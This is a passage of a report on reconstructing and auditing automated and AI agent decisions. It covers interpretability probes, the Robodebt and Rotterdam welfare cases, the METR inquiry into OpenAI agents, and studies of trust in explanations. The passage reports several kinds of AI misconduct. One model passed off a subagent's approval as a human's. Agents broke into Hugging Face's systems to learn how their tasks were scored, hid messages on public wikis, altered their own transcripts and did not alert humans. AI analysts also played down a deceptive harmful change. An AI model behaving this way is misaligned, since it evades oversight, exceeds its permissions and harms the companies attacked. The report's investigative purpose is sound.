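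An investigator checking an agent's account can therefore look for the stated reason in the J-space at the moment of the decision, and replace it with something else to see whether the decision changes. If the supplier's price was decisive, as the agent says, replacing it should change the decision. A question asked later, however, may bring information into the J-space that was not there before. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the list. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared and the model gave the right one. An agent asked about an alert's age could likewise answer correctly even if its J-space held nothing about the age when it made the recommendation.

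A routine approval may be the sort of practised task that bypasses the J-space, so the agent's account could be true even if the reason it gives is missing from the list. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misconduct. The lens also detects only concepts that have a single-token name, and it does not show how those concepts relate to one another.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 got approval for its own action from a subagent, then used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the list as the model wrote the message. Those words alone would not settle a dispute over the approval, since "fake" also appeared in a different test where the model had apparently noticed that the scenario was staged. An auditor would need the surrounding text, and preferably an exchange experiment, to tell whether the words reflected a dishonest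 approval or the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

### Agents that take many steps

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied several of these methods to an agent on live websites. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, such as a search box the page did not have.

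A probe could predict these errors before the agent began writing the action. Given one invented action and one valid one, it would rank the invented one as riskier 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the study's error rate, that would correct about 277 of every 1,000 actions and spoil about 47. Much of the benefit disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

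The researchers had less success finding a mechanism. Their best intervention on particular components corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Scrambling the list of actions often had no effect, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history. The researchers also tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the action the agent had chosen, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step.

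An investigator should therefore hold the text fixed and examine one step at a time. If the purchasing agent misread the alert at step 3 and wrote a false summary, patching at step 12 may show only that the agent relied on the summary. The investigator would have to find the earlier error in the trace and repeat the analysis there.

### Who can inspect a past decision

| What the investigator needs | Open model run by the institution | Closed model run by a provider |
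|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Available if the institution kept a copy | Only the provider has them |
| The exact tokens | In the institution's log, if it saved everything | Often split between customer and provider |
| Access to activations | Yes | Only inside the provider, or with its permission |
| Tools fitted to that model | Someone must build or obtain them | The provider may have them |
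| Expert time | Must be hired | Mostly the provider's own staff |

To reconstruct the model's activations, the investigator needs the full text that the model processed, including hidden instructions and the raw chain of thought, which the customer may never have received. If the provider has deleted its copy, nobody can reconstruct the activations exactly, even if the weights still exist.

The J-lens takes much less work to set up than a replacement model. It needs one matrix per layer, computed once for each model, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Once a replacement model has been trained, Lindsey and colleagues say, a trained person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, though testing it on the original model can take longer. Each graph covers one output token, so analyzing a run with several doubtful steps could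 take days.

For a closed model, the provider is normally the only party that can do this work, and it may also be a party to the dispute. A court that wants such evidence should ask for an independent expert with access to the provider's systems, and for all the experiments, including those that failed.

### An engineer's question or a claimant's

Most of these findings are useful mainly to engineers. If certain components make an agent ignore the dates on alerts, an engineer can look for a repair and test it. Replaying a decision with one fact changed usually shows a claimant which facts counted against her and what would have changed the result, which a diagram of features doesn't. A replay also takes less work, and an appeal body can follow the results.

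Internal evidence could help her when she suspects that the decision rested on something the model inferred. Suppose she believes the system treated her as a foreigner, although her file does not state her nationality. Her name, her address and the wording of her letters may all have suggested that she was foreign, and an investigator can't change all of these without changing much else. Swapping the inferred nationality inside the model, as Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider for the ant, would test her suspicion more directly. If the decision changed, she would have strong grounds for an appeal. An unchanged decision would not clear the system, because such swaps failed in 30% of the tests on Sonnet 4.5 even though the researchers knew the middle step.

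## Investigations of real decisions

People who investigate real decisions seldom have everything that the methods described so far require. Three inquiries each lacked something different. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, could compel officials to testify and hand over documents about a scheme for claiming back benefits. In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED tested a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers studied OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

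| | Robodebt | Rotterdam | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investigators had | Internal documents, testimony under oath, a simple formula | The model, its code and its training data | About 1,300 traces with the agents' reasoning, and the agents' messages to one another |
| What they established | Why the debts were wrong, and which warnings officials had received | Which characteristics raised a person's score | What the agents did, roughly when, and the reasons they wrote down |
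| What they could not establish | What many people had really owed | How one person's case had unfolded | Whether the written reasons produced the actions |

### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services compared the income people reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the software typically spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

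For example, a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of 26,000 dollars. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she has no work, claims a benefit, and correctly reports that she earned nothing. The software divides 26,000 dollars by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each one, including the 13 when she had no income.

The real benefit rules were more complicated, but an invented one is enough to show the effect. Suppose the benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. With no earnings, she was entitled to the full 550. On the averaged income, the benefit falls by

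0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = 450

which leaves 100 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt comes to 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it goes wrong for those with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. The department could not use the annual figure to tell these groups apart. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so an annual total of 26,000 dollars was consistent with a large debt, a small one or none. *Auditable Agents* implies that whether someone owed a debt, and how much, is undecidable when the record lacks a required field. The department sent debt notices anyway and, according to the Federal Court, wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

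### Why nobody could see a simple formula

Anyone with the right payslips could have checked one of these debts in a few minutes, but it was hard to know that there was anything to check. The department's letters asked people to confirm their annual income and did not properly explain that the department would average the figure if they failed to respond. The total was often correct, so a recipient who looked at it would have found nothing wrong.

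Many people also no longer had the payslips. The department asked about income from several years earlier, although its benefits agency, Centrelink, had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had often asked employers for the details before raising a debt, but Robodebt largely dropped that step and left claimants to produce the evidence.

The Commission's most important findings concerned how institutions handled the formula. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year mentioned neither averaging nor a need for new legislation. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal began ruling against averaged debts in 2017. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants were unlikely to learn of them. The Commission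 also found that officials misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. In 2018, an outside law firm advised that the practice was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The government conceded the legal point only in November 2019, when a single claimant took it to court.

A perfect trace of the software would have recorded the annual income, the division by 26 and the debt. That is enough to show that the calculation was unsound, but not who had known that the scheme was unlawful. The evidence about who had known came from memos, emails, drafts and testimony, and it changed the legal position as well as the historical account. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement with the claimants saw little in the material before him to suggest that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In 2025, after the Commission had brought the warnings to light, the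 government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars.

The Commission had weaker evidence about states of mind. Many witnesses said they could not remember, so it had to infer what they understood from the documents, and some of the people it criticised reject its conclusions. It also did not calculate what each alleged debtor had actually owed. Nobody could have done that for many of them without fortnightly records, and the government had already announced in 2020 that it would refund the money it had collected on averaged debts.

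### What the journalists could test in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of breaking the rules. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, family situation, command of Dutch and caseworkers' assessments. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Even someone who read every tree would have struggled to explain why one recipient scored higher than another.

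Lighthouse Reports had asked authorities across Europe for systems of this kind, and most refused. Rotterdam disclosed enough for the journalists to run the model themselves. They compared the scores of different groups in the training data, then changed individual characteristics to see how each one affected the score. They also invented recipients who differed in several ways at once. A person who has recently arrived in the country will usually differ from other recipients in more than one field, so changing only one field can produce a person who could not exist.

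The tests showed that the model tended to give higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. They also helped expose a fault in how the city had prepared its data. The model received some of the caseworkers' written comments only as a yes or no for whether a comment existed, so praise could count the same as criticism. Experts who reviewed the results thought the model was not much better than choosing people at random. The list of 315 variables, which the city could have published without the model, would have shown that the model used language skills, but not whether poor Dutch raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

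The journalists were less able to explain what had happened to one person. In an invented example, a city investigates the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and the lowest score among them is 0.63. A recipient with poor Dutch scores 0.66, but the model would have given her 0.61 if her Dutch had been good. Her language skills therefore determined whether she was investigated. If the lowest selected score had been 0.60, the city would have investigated her either way. That cut-off depends on everybody else's scores, so anyone reconstructing the decision needs the ranking from that day as well as the model and her complete file.

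Even the ranking would cover only the model's selection of people for investigation. Officials then decided what to do about their benefits, so establishing why a particular woman lost hers would also require the notes of her interview, the rule the official applied and the evidence for the alleged breach.

The training data were also a poor basis for some conclusions, because they described people the city had already investigated, who were not a representative sample of everyone on welfare. The gap between the average scores of men and women could therefore have been different among all 30,000 recipients. Changing one person's recorded sex and running the model again avoids this problem, because the result concerns only the model and that record. Neither test shows intent, since a model can penalise women without anybody having meant it to, and the journalists had far less power than the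 Commission to find out what officials knew. The tests also came too late to protect the people the model had ranked, because the city had stopped using it in 2021 after its audit office criticised it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The third inquiry, unlike the other two, had a detailed record of individual runs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on security tasks when many of them found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then gave access to two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

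The researchers spent six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, and how they reasoned about it. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which showed each agent's actions beside its raw chain of thought, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

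The researchers had much better access than outside investigators usually get. Even a paying customer often receives only a summary of the reasoning, and a losing bidder would probably receive less. But the researchers had to request data from OpenAI and rely on the company to select it, because they could not search its systems themselves.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

OpenAI's first selections left out most of the relevant activity. The company supplied about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the researchers could not directly tell what that search had missed. The message board gave them an independent record to compare with the transcripts. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three to an agent. OpenAI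 searched more closely and matched six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find agents that had interacted with the board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote each one, and six more to the agent probably responsible. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity.

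The sample alone does not quite support the first of these figures. With one untraced message in 100, a 95% interval for the share written by agents outside the dataset runs from almost zero to about 5.4%. For the share traced to an exact origin, 93 of the 100, the interval is 86% to 97%. Both results are good enough for a general account of what the agents did, but they cannot rule out that something important happened in the missing part, since a single action can matter more than many routine messages.

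The sample also came from only one message board, so it could not reveal agents that communicated elsewhere or read the board without posting. The researchers searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, which they think carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the computers running the agents sometimes returned to an earlier state, which erased recent activity. Two of the 100 messages came from one such gap. The agent that sent them later wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. Agents had also altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests. A hash chain would not have exposed entries that were already false when the software recorded them.

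### Times rebuilt from glimpses of a clock

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as in a website's response, and estimated the other times by spacing the entries evenly.

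Suppose an agent saw that it was 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the method places it at 14:10. This works well if all the steps take about the same time. If the agent spent the first 25 minutes waiting for one command to finish, entry 220 happened after 14:26, and the estimate is more than 15 minutes too early.

To test the method, the researchers hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring times. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These tests mostly covered stretches in which agents saw the time often, where the method works best. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

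The reconstructed times are therefore good evidence that one phase of the attack came several hours after another, but weak evidence of which of two agents had an idea first when the estimates are minutes apart, especially near the beginning or end of a run. One event seemed to happen before the message board existed, and the researchers think that either the estimate or their classification of the event was wrong. A benefits office that records the time of every action, which takes only a few bytes, would spare its investigators this work.

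### Reasons without a replay

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most useful test of why the agents acted, which was to restart an agent from the moment it found the message board, remove a request from another agent, and see whether it still joined in. The remaining 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers could use, but a replay with Sol would have been weak evidence about the internal model.

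The investigators had to rely on what the agents had written. For the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they used AI to label the reasons that appeared in each agent's chain of thought. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score its task, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
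| Shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the software chose the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%. METR concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scoring and less at stealing answers. It acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to check the labels carefully. With counts of 97 and 89, the safest reading is that most agents mentioned both.

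The labels also give little information about causes. An agent may write that it wants information about the scoring and still join mainly because hundreds of other agents have already done so. The researchers think the security test contributed to the behaviour, because many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The test's designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks were like this. This explanation fits the order of events in the transcripts, but confirming it would require running similar agents on tasks they could solve.

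The evidence is stronger on whether the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. Many explicitly wrote that it was before they took the later actions. The researchers found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its assignment, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Even if 30 transcripts contain no such case, the true share could still be about 10%. They also searched the full set for agents that tried to alert a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

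### Analysts that took the agents' side

There was too much evidence for people to read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had contained only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI.

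These analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which the researchers had to check. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers caught these mistakes, some only after a while, and expect that others remain.

A more systematic problem was that the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change with a harmless description, and the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had overstated its seriousness, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished. His description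 fits the earlier experiments in which an AI reviewer missed more violations after reading the full reasoning.

The choice of model made this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR says it noticed no deliberate deception by its analysts but could not rule it out. A model from another developer might have had different blind spots. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains that the company used GLM 5.2, an open model, in its own investigation. Investigators could also include a few transcripts with known violations and count how many the analysts find, which would at least give them an error rate.

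The report is most reliable on who communicated with whom and what they did. It is least reliable on the character of their reasoning, because those findings depend much more on the analysts' judgement. Once an analyst has located the action that wrote a message, a person can check it in the transcript. But a claim that an agent acted out of concern for its peers requires somebody to interpret long passages full of private jargon.

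### An inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The researchers could not examine the agents' earlier unauthorised message boards or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

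Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times, in the article republished by The Indian Express, that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in to OpenAI's systems probably revealed more about how serious the incident was. His criticism carries some weight because one of his staff was on the team. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, though in less depth, and the researchers had not seen it before publication or checked its claims.

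OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100, so they paraphrased others. They say nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers cannot check this because the transcripts remain with OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out in the same New York Times article in The Indian Express that inspectors get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

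Dependence on the company can affect an inquiry even when nobody censors it. METR accepted no payment beyond the computing credit, but it discloses in a footnote that it was conscious of needing good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and it says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Such pressure is a good argument for giving investigators a legal right of access, as the Robodebt Commission had.

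Still, the voluntary arrangement worked better than its critics might have expected. In early August, the researchers asked for broader data and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted that offer at first because collecting the data would take time, but it supplied most of the data after the tracing exercise showed how incomplete the first set was. An independent team that stopped after the two days originally planned would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the New York Times, as republished in The Indian Express, that the researchers' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

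### What victims and bystanders recovered

Hugging Face and a security company also reconstructed parts of the same incident, without access to OpenAI. Hugging Face used its own logs and some that the agents had left on an outside machine. According to SC World's *Dead drops in public*, a security company's account of the incident, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July. The security company found two public repositories where the agents had stored files, and it retrieved 510 of the 544 items there. Their upload times covered about eight and a half hours, or some 8% of the roughly 108-hour attack.

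The most extensive public reconstruction is Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026. The work began after the founders of a small software company learned on 11 September that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this, they came across fragments of code in public web links. Over the next two weeks, they and several AI safety researchers collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had used.

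Evidence that outsiders find on the internet needs proof of its origin. Some of the code referred to internal systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI, which was a good reason to connect it with the attack. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what its own investigators had found, and this confirmation is strong because they had compiled their evidence independently. Hugging Face had known that the agents used such links but had not known about this collection, which had been publicly accessible for more than two months.

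Swarm traces has also published its dataset, with passwords, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems removed. Anyone can therefore check much of its work, which is not possible with the transcripts at OpenAI. But a recovered script shows only that an agent prepared it and probably tried to run it. Finding out whether it succeeded requires the target system's logs, and the agent's stated reason for writing it may be in a transcript that only OpenAI holds.

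The security company's account shows how outside evidence can differ from inside evidence. SC World describes "an autonomous AI agent" that was apparently trying to obtain the solution to its test. This was a reasonable reading from the victim's side, since the activity shared tools and a target, but the transcripts revealed about 700 agents and a more complicated set of aims. The outside evidence alone would have badly misled an investigator trying to decide whether one faulty run or a widespread tendency was responsible.

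Outsiders have also found incidents that companies had not announced. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how four researchers discovered thousands of messages that agents had left on publicly editable wikis. The edit history of a dormant German wiki showed about 13,000 changes in the week from 16 June, then none until a last burst at the start of July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, but the edit history does not show why they stopped or how they had found the wiki. He also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

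Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), which describes the agents on the German wiki as "believed to be OpenAI's". That caution is appropriate because agents from different companies may use the same public services, and a message on a wiki does not reliably identify the model that wrote it.

### Agents that nobody could identify

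Sometimes investigators cannot identify the operator. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by the nonprofit research group Transluce, includes two volunteer posts from October 2026 marked "Model and operator unknown". In one, agents appear to have searched historical newspapers across five archives. In the other, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from a well-known AI test, and one agent split its code across 42 web addresses.

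The volunteers could reconstruct much of what these agents did and guess the task from it, but they could not tell who had set the task, which model had carried it out, or whether anyone had approved the method. A third post on the list, which covers runs of public benchmarks, names the models involved. But a model's name does not identify the operator, because thousands of customers may use the same model.

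An unidentified agent is a worse problem for the person it harms than an incomplete log. The claimant in Rotterdam knew which city to ask, and Hugging Face could compare its findings with OpenAI's. If an unidentified agent damages a website, the owner has nobody to ask for the trace, the instructions or the name of the person responsible. The website's log may contain an internet address, but if the agent worked through a public service, as these did, the address will probably belong to that service. The owner could then ask the service which customer sent the request, but it may have kept no record or may refuse to disclose one without a court order.

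## Why people distrust decisions they cannot follow, and what changes their minds

An institution that can reconstruct a decision may still fail to convince the person it affects. She may have several reasons for doubt, and evidence that resolves one may not resolve the others.

### Where the distrust comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. The institution may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or the model may combine so many factors that even its developers cannot follow it.

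Each case calls for a different remedy. If a benefits office hides its list of warning signs, publishing the list would help a claimant. If the office has published its code, she may need an adviser who can read it. If the model is too complex for any adviser to follow, as in Rotterdam, someone with access can still test it. Secrecy alone can prevent people from following a decision, even when the formula is simple, as it was in Robodebt.

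Some people understand a decision but distrust it because they cannot argue with it. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to be able to influence them. In its online study, people who wanted more control over their lives more strongly preferred a human reviewer. Someone who hopes to influence the reviewer wants a favourable result, which may not be the correct one. But a claimant with a real error in her file also needs to reach someone who can change the result.

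Doubt about the institution's motives is harder to remove, because the institution cannot do it alone. A losing bidder who suspects that a director favours supplier S-17 already doubts the company's honesty, so its explanation is unlikely to reassure him. He might believe an outsider with full access to the evidence, though the METR inquiry showed how much a company under investigation can control what outsiders see.

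### What the public tells researchers

Surveys show a lot of distrust but rarely separate its causes. In one of the largest, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG to question more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They reported that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with 39% willing in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. These figures are useful for comparing countries, but they are poor predictors of how a claimant will react to a letter that stops her benefit.

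Smaller studies suggest that her reaction will depend heavily on what is at stake. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the UK government, the setting affected participants' trust more than how much they already knew about technology or trusted it. They considered how likely and how severe a bad outcome would be.

The same participants had little personal interest in reading about algorithms, yet they wanted institutions to make every category of information available. This is reasonable, because journalists and experts can check published information on everyone's behalf. But Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing they could get an explanation made people feel they understood an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without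 good reason. A public register could therefore increase trust even if nobody has checked its entries.

Surveys also record attitudes, which may differ from what people do. A claimant who distrusts a decision may still accept it because an appeal would take months. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of a news service whose users said they wanted explanations for its recommendations, but opened no more articles than before when they got them. Appeal rates and complaints would be better evidence of conduct, although they also depend on how easy it is to appeal.

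### What officials say about overseeing agents

Officials also have reason for doubt, since they may have to answer for a system they cannot observe. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how their organisations oversee digital projects. Data protection or security specialists typically became involved when something changed, such as when a project started or began using a new kind of data, but they did not generally keep monitoring the project after approving it.

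This arrangement may work for software that does the same thing every day, but an official who approved a purchasing agent in January would learn nothing from that approval about the irregular purchase in June. She could not adjust her trust in the agent to its conduct, because she would receive no information about it. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must take on more of the oversight. They also report that staff in these departments are already overloaded and often have limited digital skills.

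Some interviewees had narrowed their projects before involving the compliance teams because they expected a fight. An institution's approval file may therefore omit more ambitious plans that officials never submitted. The researchers recruited all six officials through an AI course that the first author coordinated, so they probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues.

BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) describes similar confusion in ten countries, based on about 20 interviews with officials, regulators, vendors and other experts. One Australian agency had found 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information. Officials were often unsure what evidence was sufficient and who had the authority to decide. One interviewee said of agents that it was like building "a governance framework for humans, but they're not humans." BCG is a consulting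 firm that argues for faster adoption of AI in government, so its emphasis on the downsides of caution deserves somewhat less weight. The complaint about duplicated paperwork is still credible, and it is compatible with the German interviews, because an agency can ask for the same form many times and still have no record of what its agent did.

*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 empirical studies of public bodies that had tried to put responsible AI principles into practice. It counts 75 measures, such as audits, staff training, citizen panels and explanation tools. Explanation tools increased public trust in some places, for example where Finnish municipal staff adapted the explanations to different audiences. But in several cases the tools made a system visible without making it understandable. People who received information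 they could not interpret tended to rely on the system more instead of questioning it.

Training had a similar side effect in some of the studies. It was meant to make staff more critical, but some depended on the system more afterwards. Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to infer causes that the original studies did not state. Nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia, where people tend to trust public bodies more than people in most countries do. The team searched the literature in March 2024, too early to find much about agents.

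### Four kinds of explanation for a refusal

Binns and colleagues tested directly whether explanations make automated decisions seem more just. They invented cases in which a computer decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion, denying a driver the cheapest insurance, or freezing a bank account. Most participants received one of four kinds of explanation with each case:

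- input influence: how strongly each fact counted for or against the person
- sensitivity: how much a fact would have to change to alter the decision
- case-based: a similar past case and how it turned out
- demographic: how often people of the same age, gender or occupation got each result

The sensitivity style is close to a counterfactual explanation. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, including "The decision-making process was fair", on a five-point scale.

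Nineteen people in a laboratory thought aloud as they judged decisions and the explanations given for them. Several objected to judging a person by statistics about others, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Participants were more forgiving when an explanation told the person what to do differently. One approved of a bank's refusal of a loan because the bank had told the applicant that a higher income or a smaller loan would have changed the answer, but another saw no use for a statistic about how often women had their accounts frozen.

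In an online study, 325 people each saw 12 cases, always with the same kind of explanation or with none. The kind of explanation made almost no difference to their ratings. When another 65 people compared all four kinds for the same refused applicant, the differences were clear. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently when compared with the sensitivity style.

A real claimant normally receives one explanation, so the larger study is closer to her situation, and it suggests that the style of a letter matters little. However, Binns and colleagues think that people who saw the same style 12 times may have stopped paying attention to it. A claimant reading a single letter about her own benefit would probably still pay attention to the style.

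Understanding a process was also quite different from accepting its result. Finding the outcome deserved had a correlation of 0.69 with finding the process fair, but only 0.36 with understanding it, where 1 would be a perfect match.

None of these decisions affected the participants, and nobody could appeal. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves and deliberately did not examine whether they were faithful to a model. The study therefore shows how people react to an explanation's form, and an institution could give an unfaithful explanation in any of the four forms.

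People may judge a decision more by whether they like the result than by any explanation of it. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) varied an algorithm's decision and the description of how developers had built the algorithm. People considered the algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their judgement more than learning that it was heavily biased against particular groups. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed US Facebook users decisions about which posts to remove. Users regarded panels of experts as more legitimate than algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. An institution that surveys only successful applicants will therefore overestimate how fair people consider its system.

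### When more information reduced trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, ran his experiment in a real online course, where the results mattered to the participants. Learners graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades to correct for markers who were too harsh, too lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to three levels of information about their own grade. One group saw only the grade. A second also read a short explanation of how the software corrected for bias, and a third saw the explanation, the original grades and the adjustments.

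The learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given themselves.

| What the learner saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after a grade close to expectations |
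|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The explanation, the original grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, the explanation raised trust by 0.70, but the extra data lowered it by more than that. Kizilcec suggests that the data confused them or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. He concludes that designers should aim for moderate transparency.

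That conclusion goes further than Kizilcec's evidence. The 103 learners were split into six groups of about 17 on average. The explanation also told learners that the software corrected for bias, which reassured them as well as informed them. More importantly, Kizilcec did not measure whether the grades were right. If a learner saw that her peers had given her very different grades, losing trust may have been sensible, and an auditor would want her to have the data for that reason.

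### Explanations from government

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compares two ways governments can be transparent about algorithms. Accessibility means opening the algorithm to inspection, and explainability means giving understandable reasons for a decision. The study tested both in two hypothetical situations, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explainability had the stronger effect on trust, and it also partly increased trust in the official who handled the case. But the effects differed between the two situations, so an approach that reassures visa applicants may not reassure people suspected of fraud.

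Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. They also found that explanations increased trust, but in China accessibility, meaning whether the algorithm was open to inspection, mattered as well. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the outcome as mixed. Explanations have therefore increased trust in two very different countries, while the value of opening the algorithm to inspection may depend on the country.

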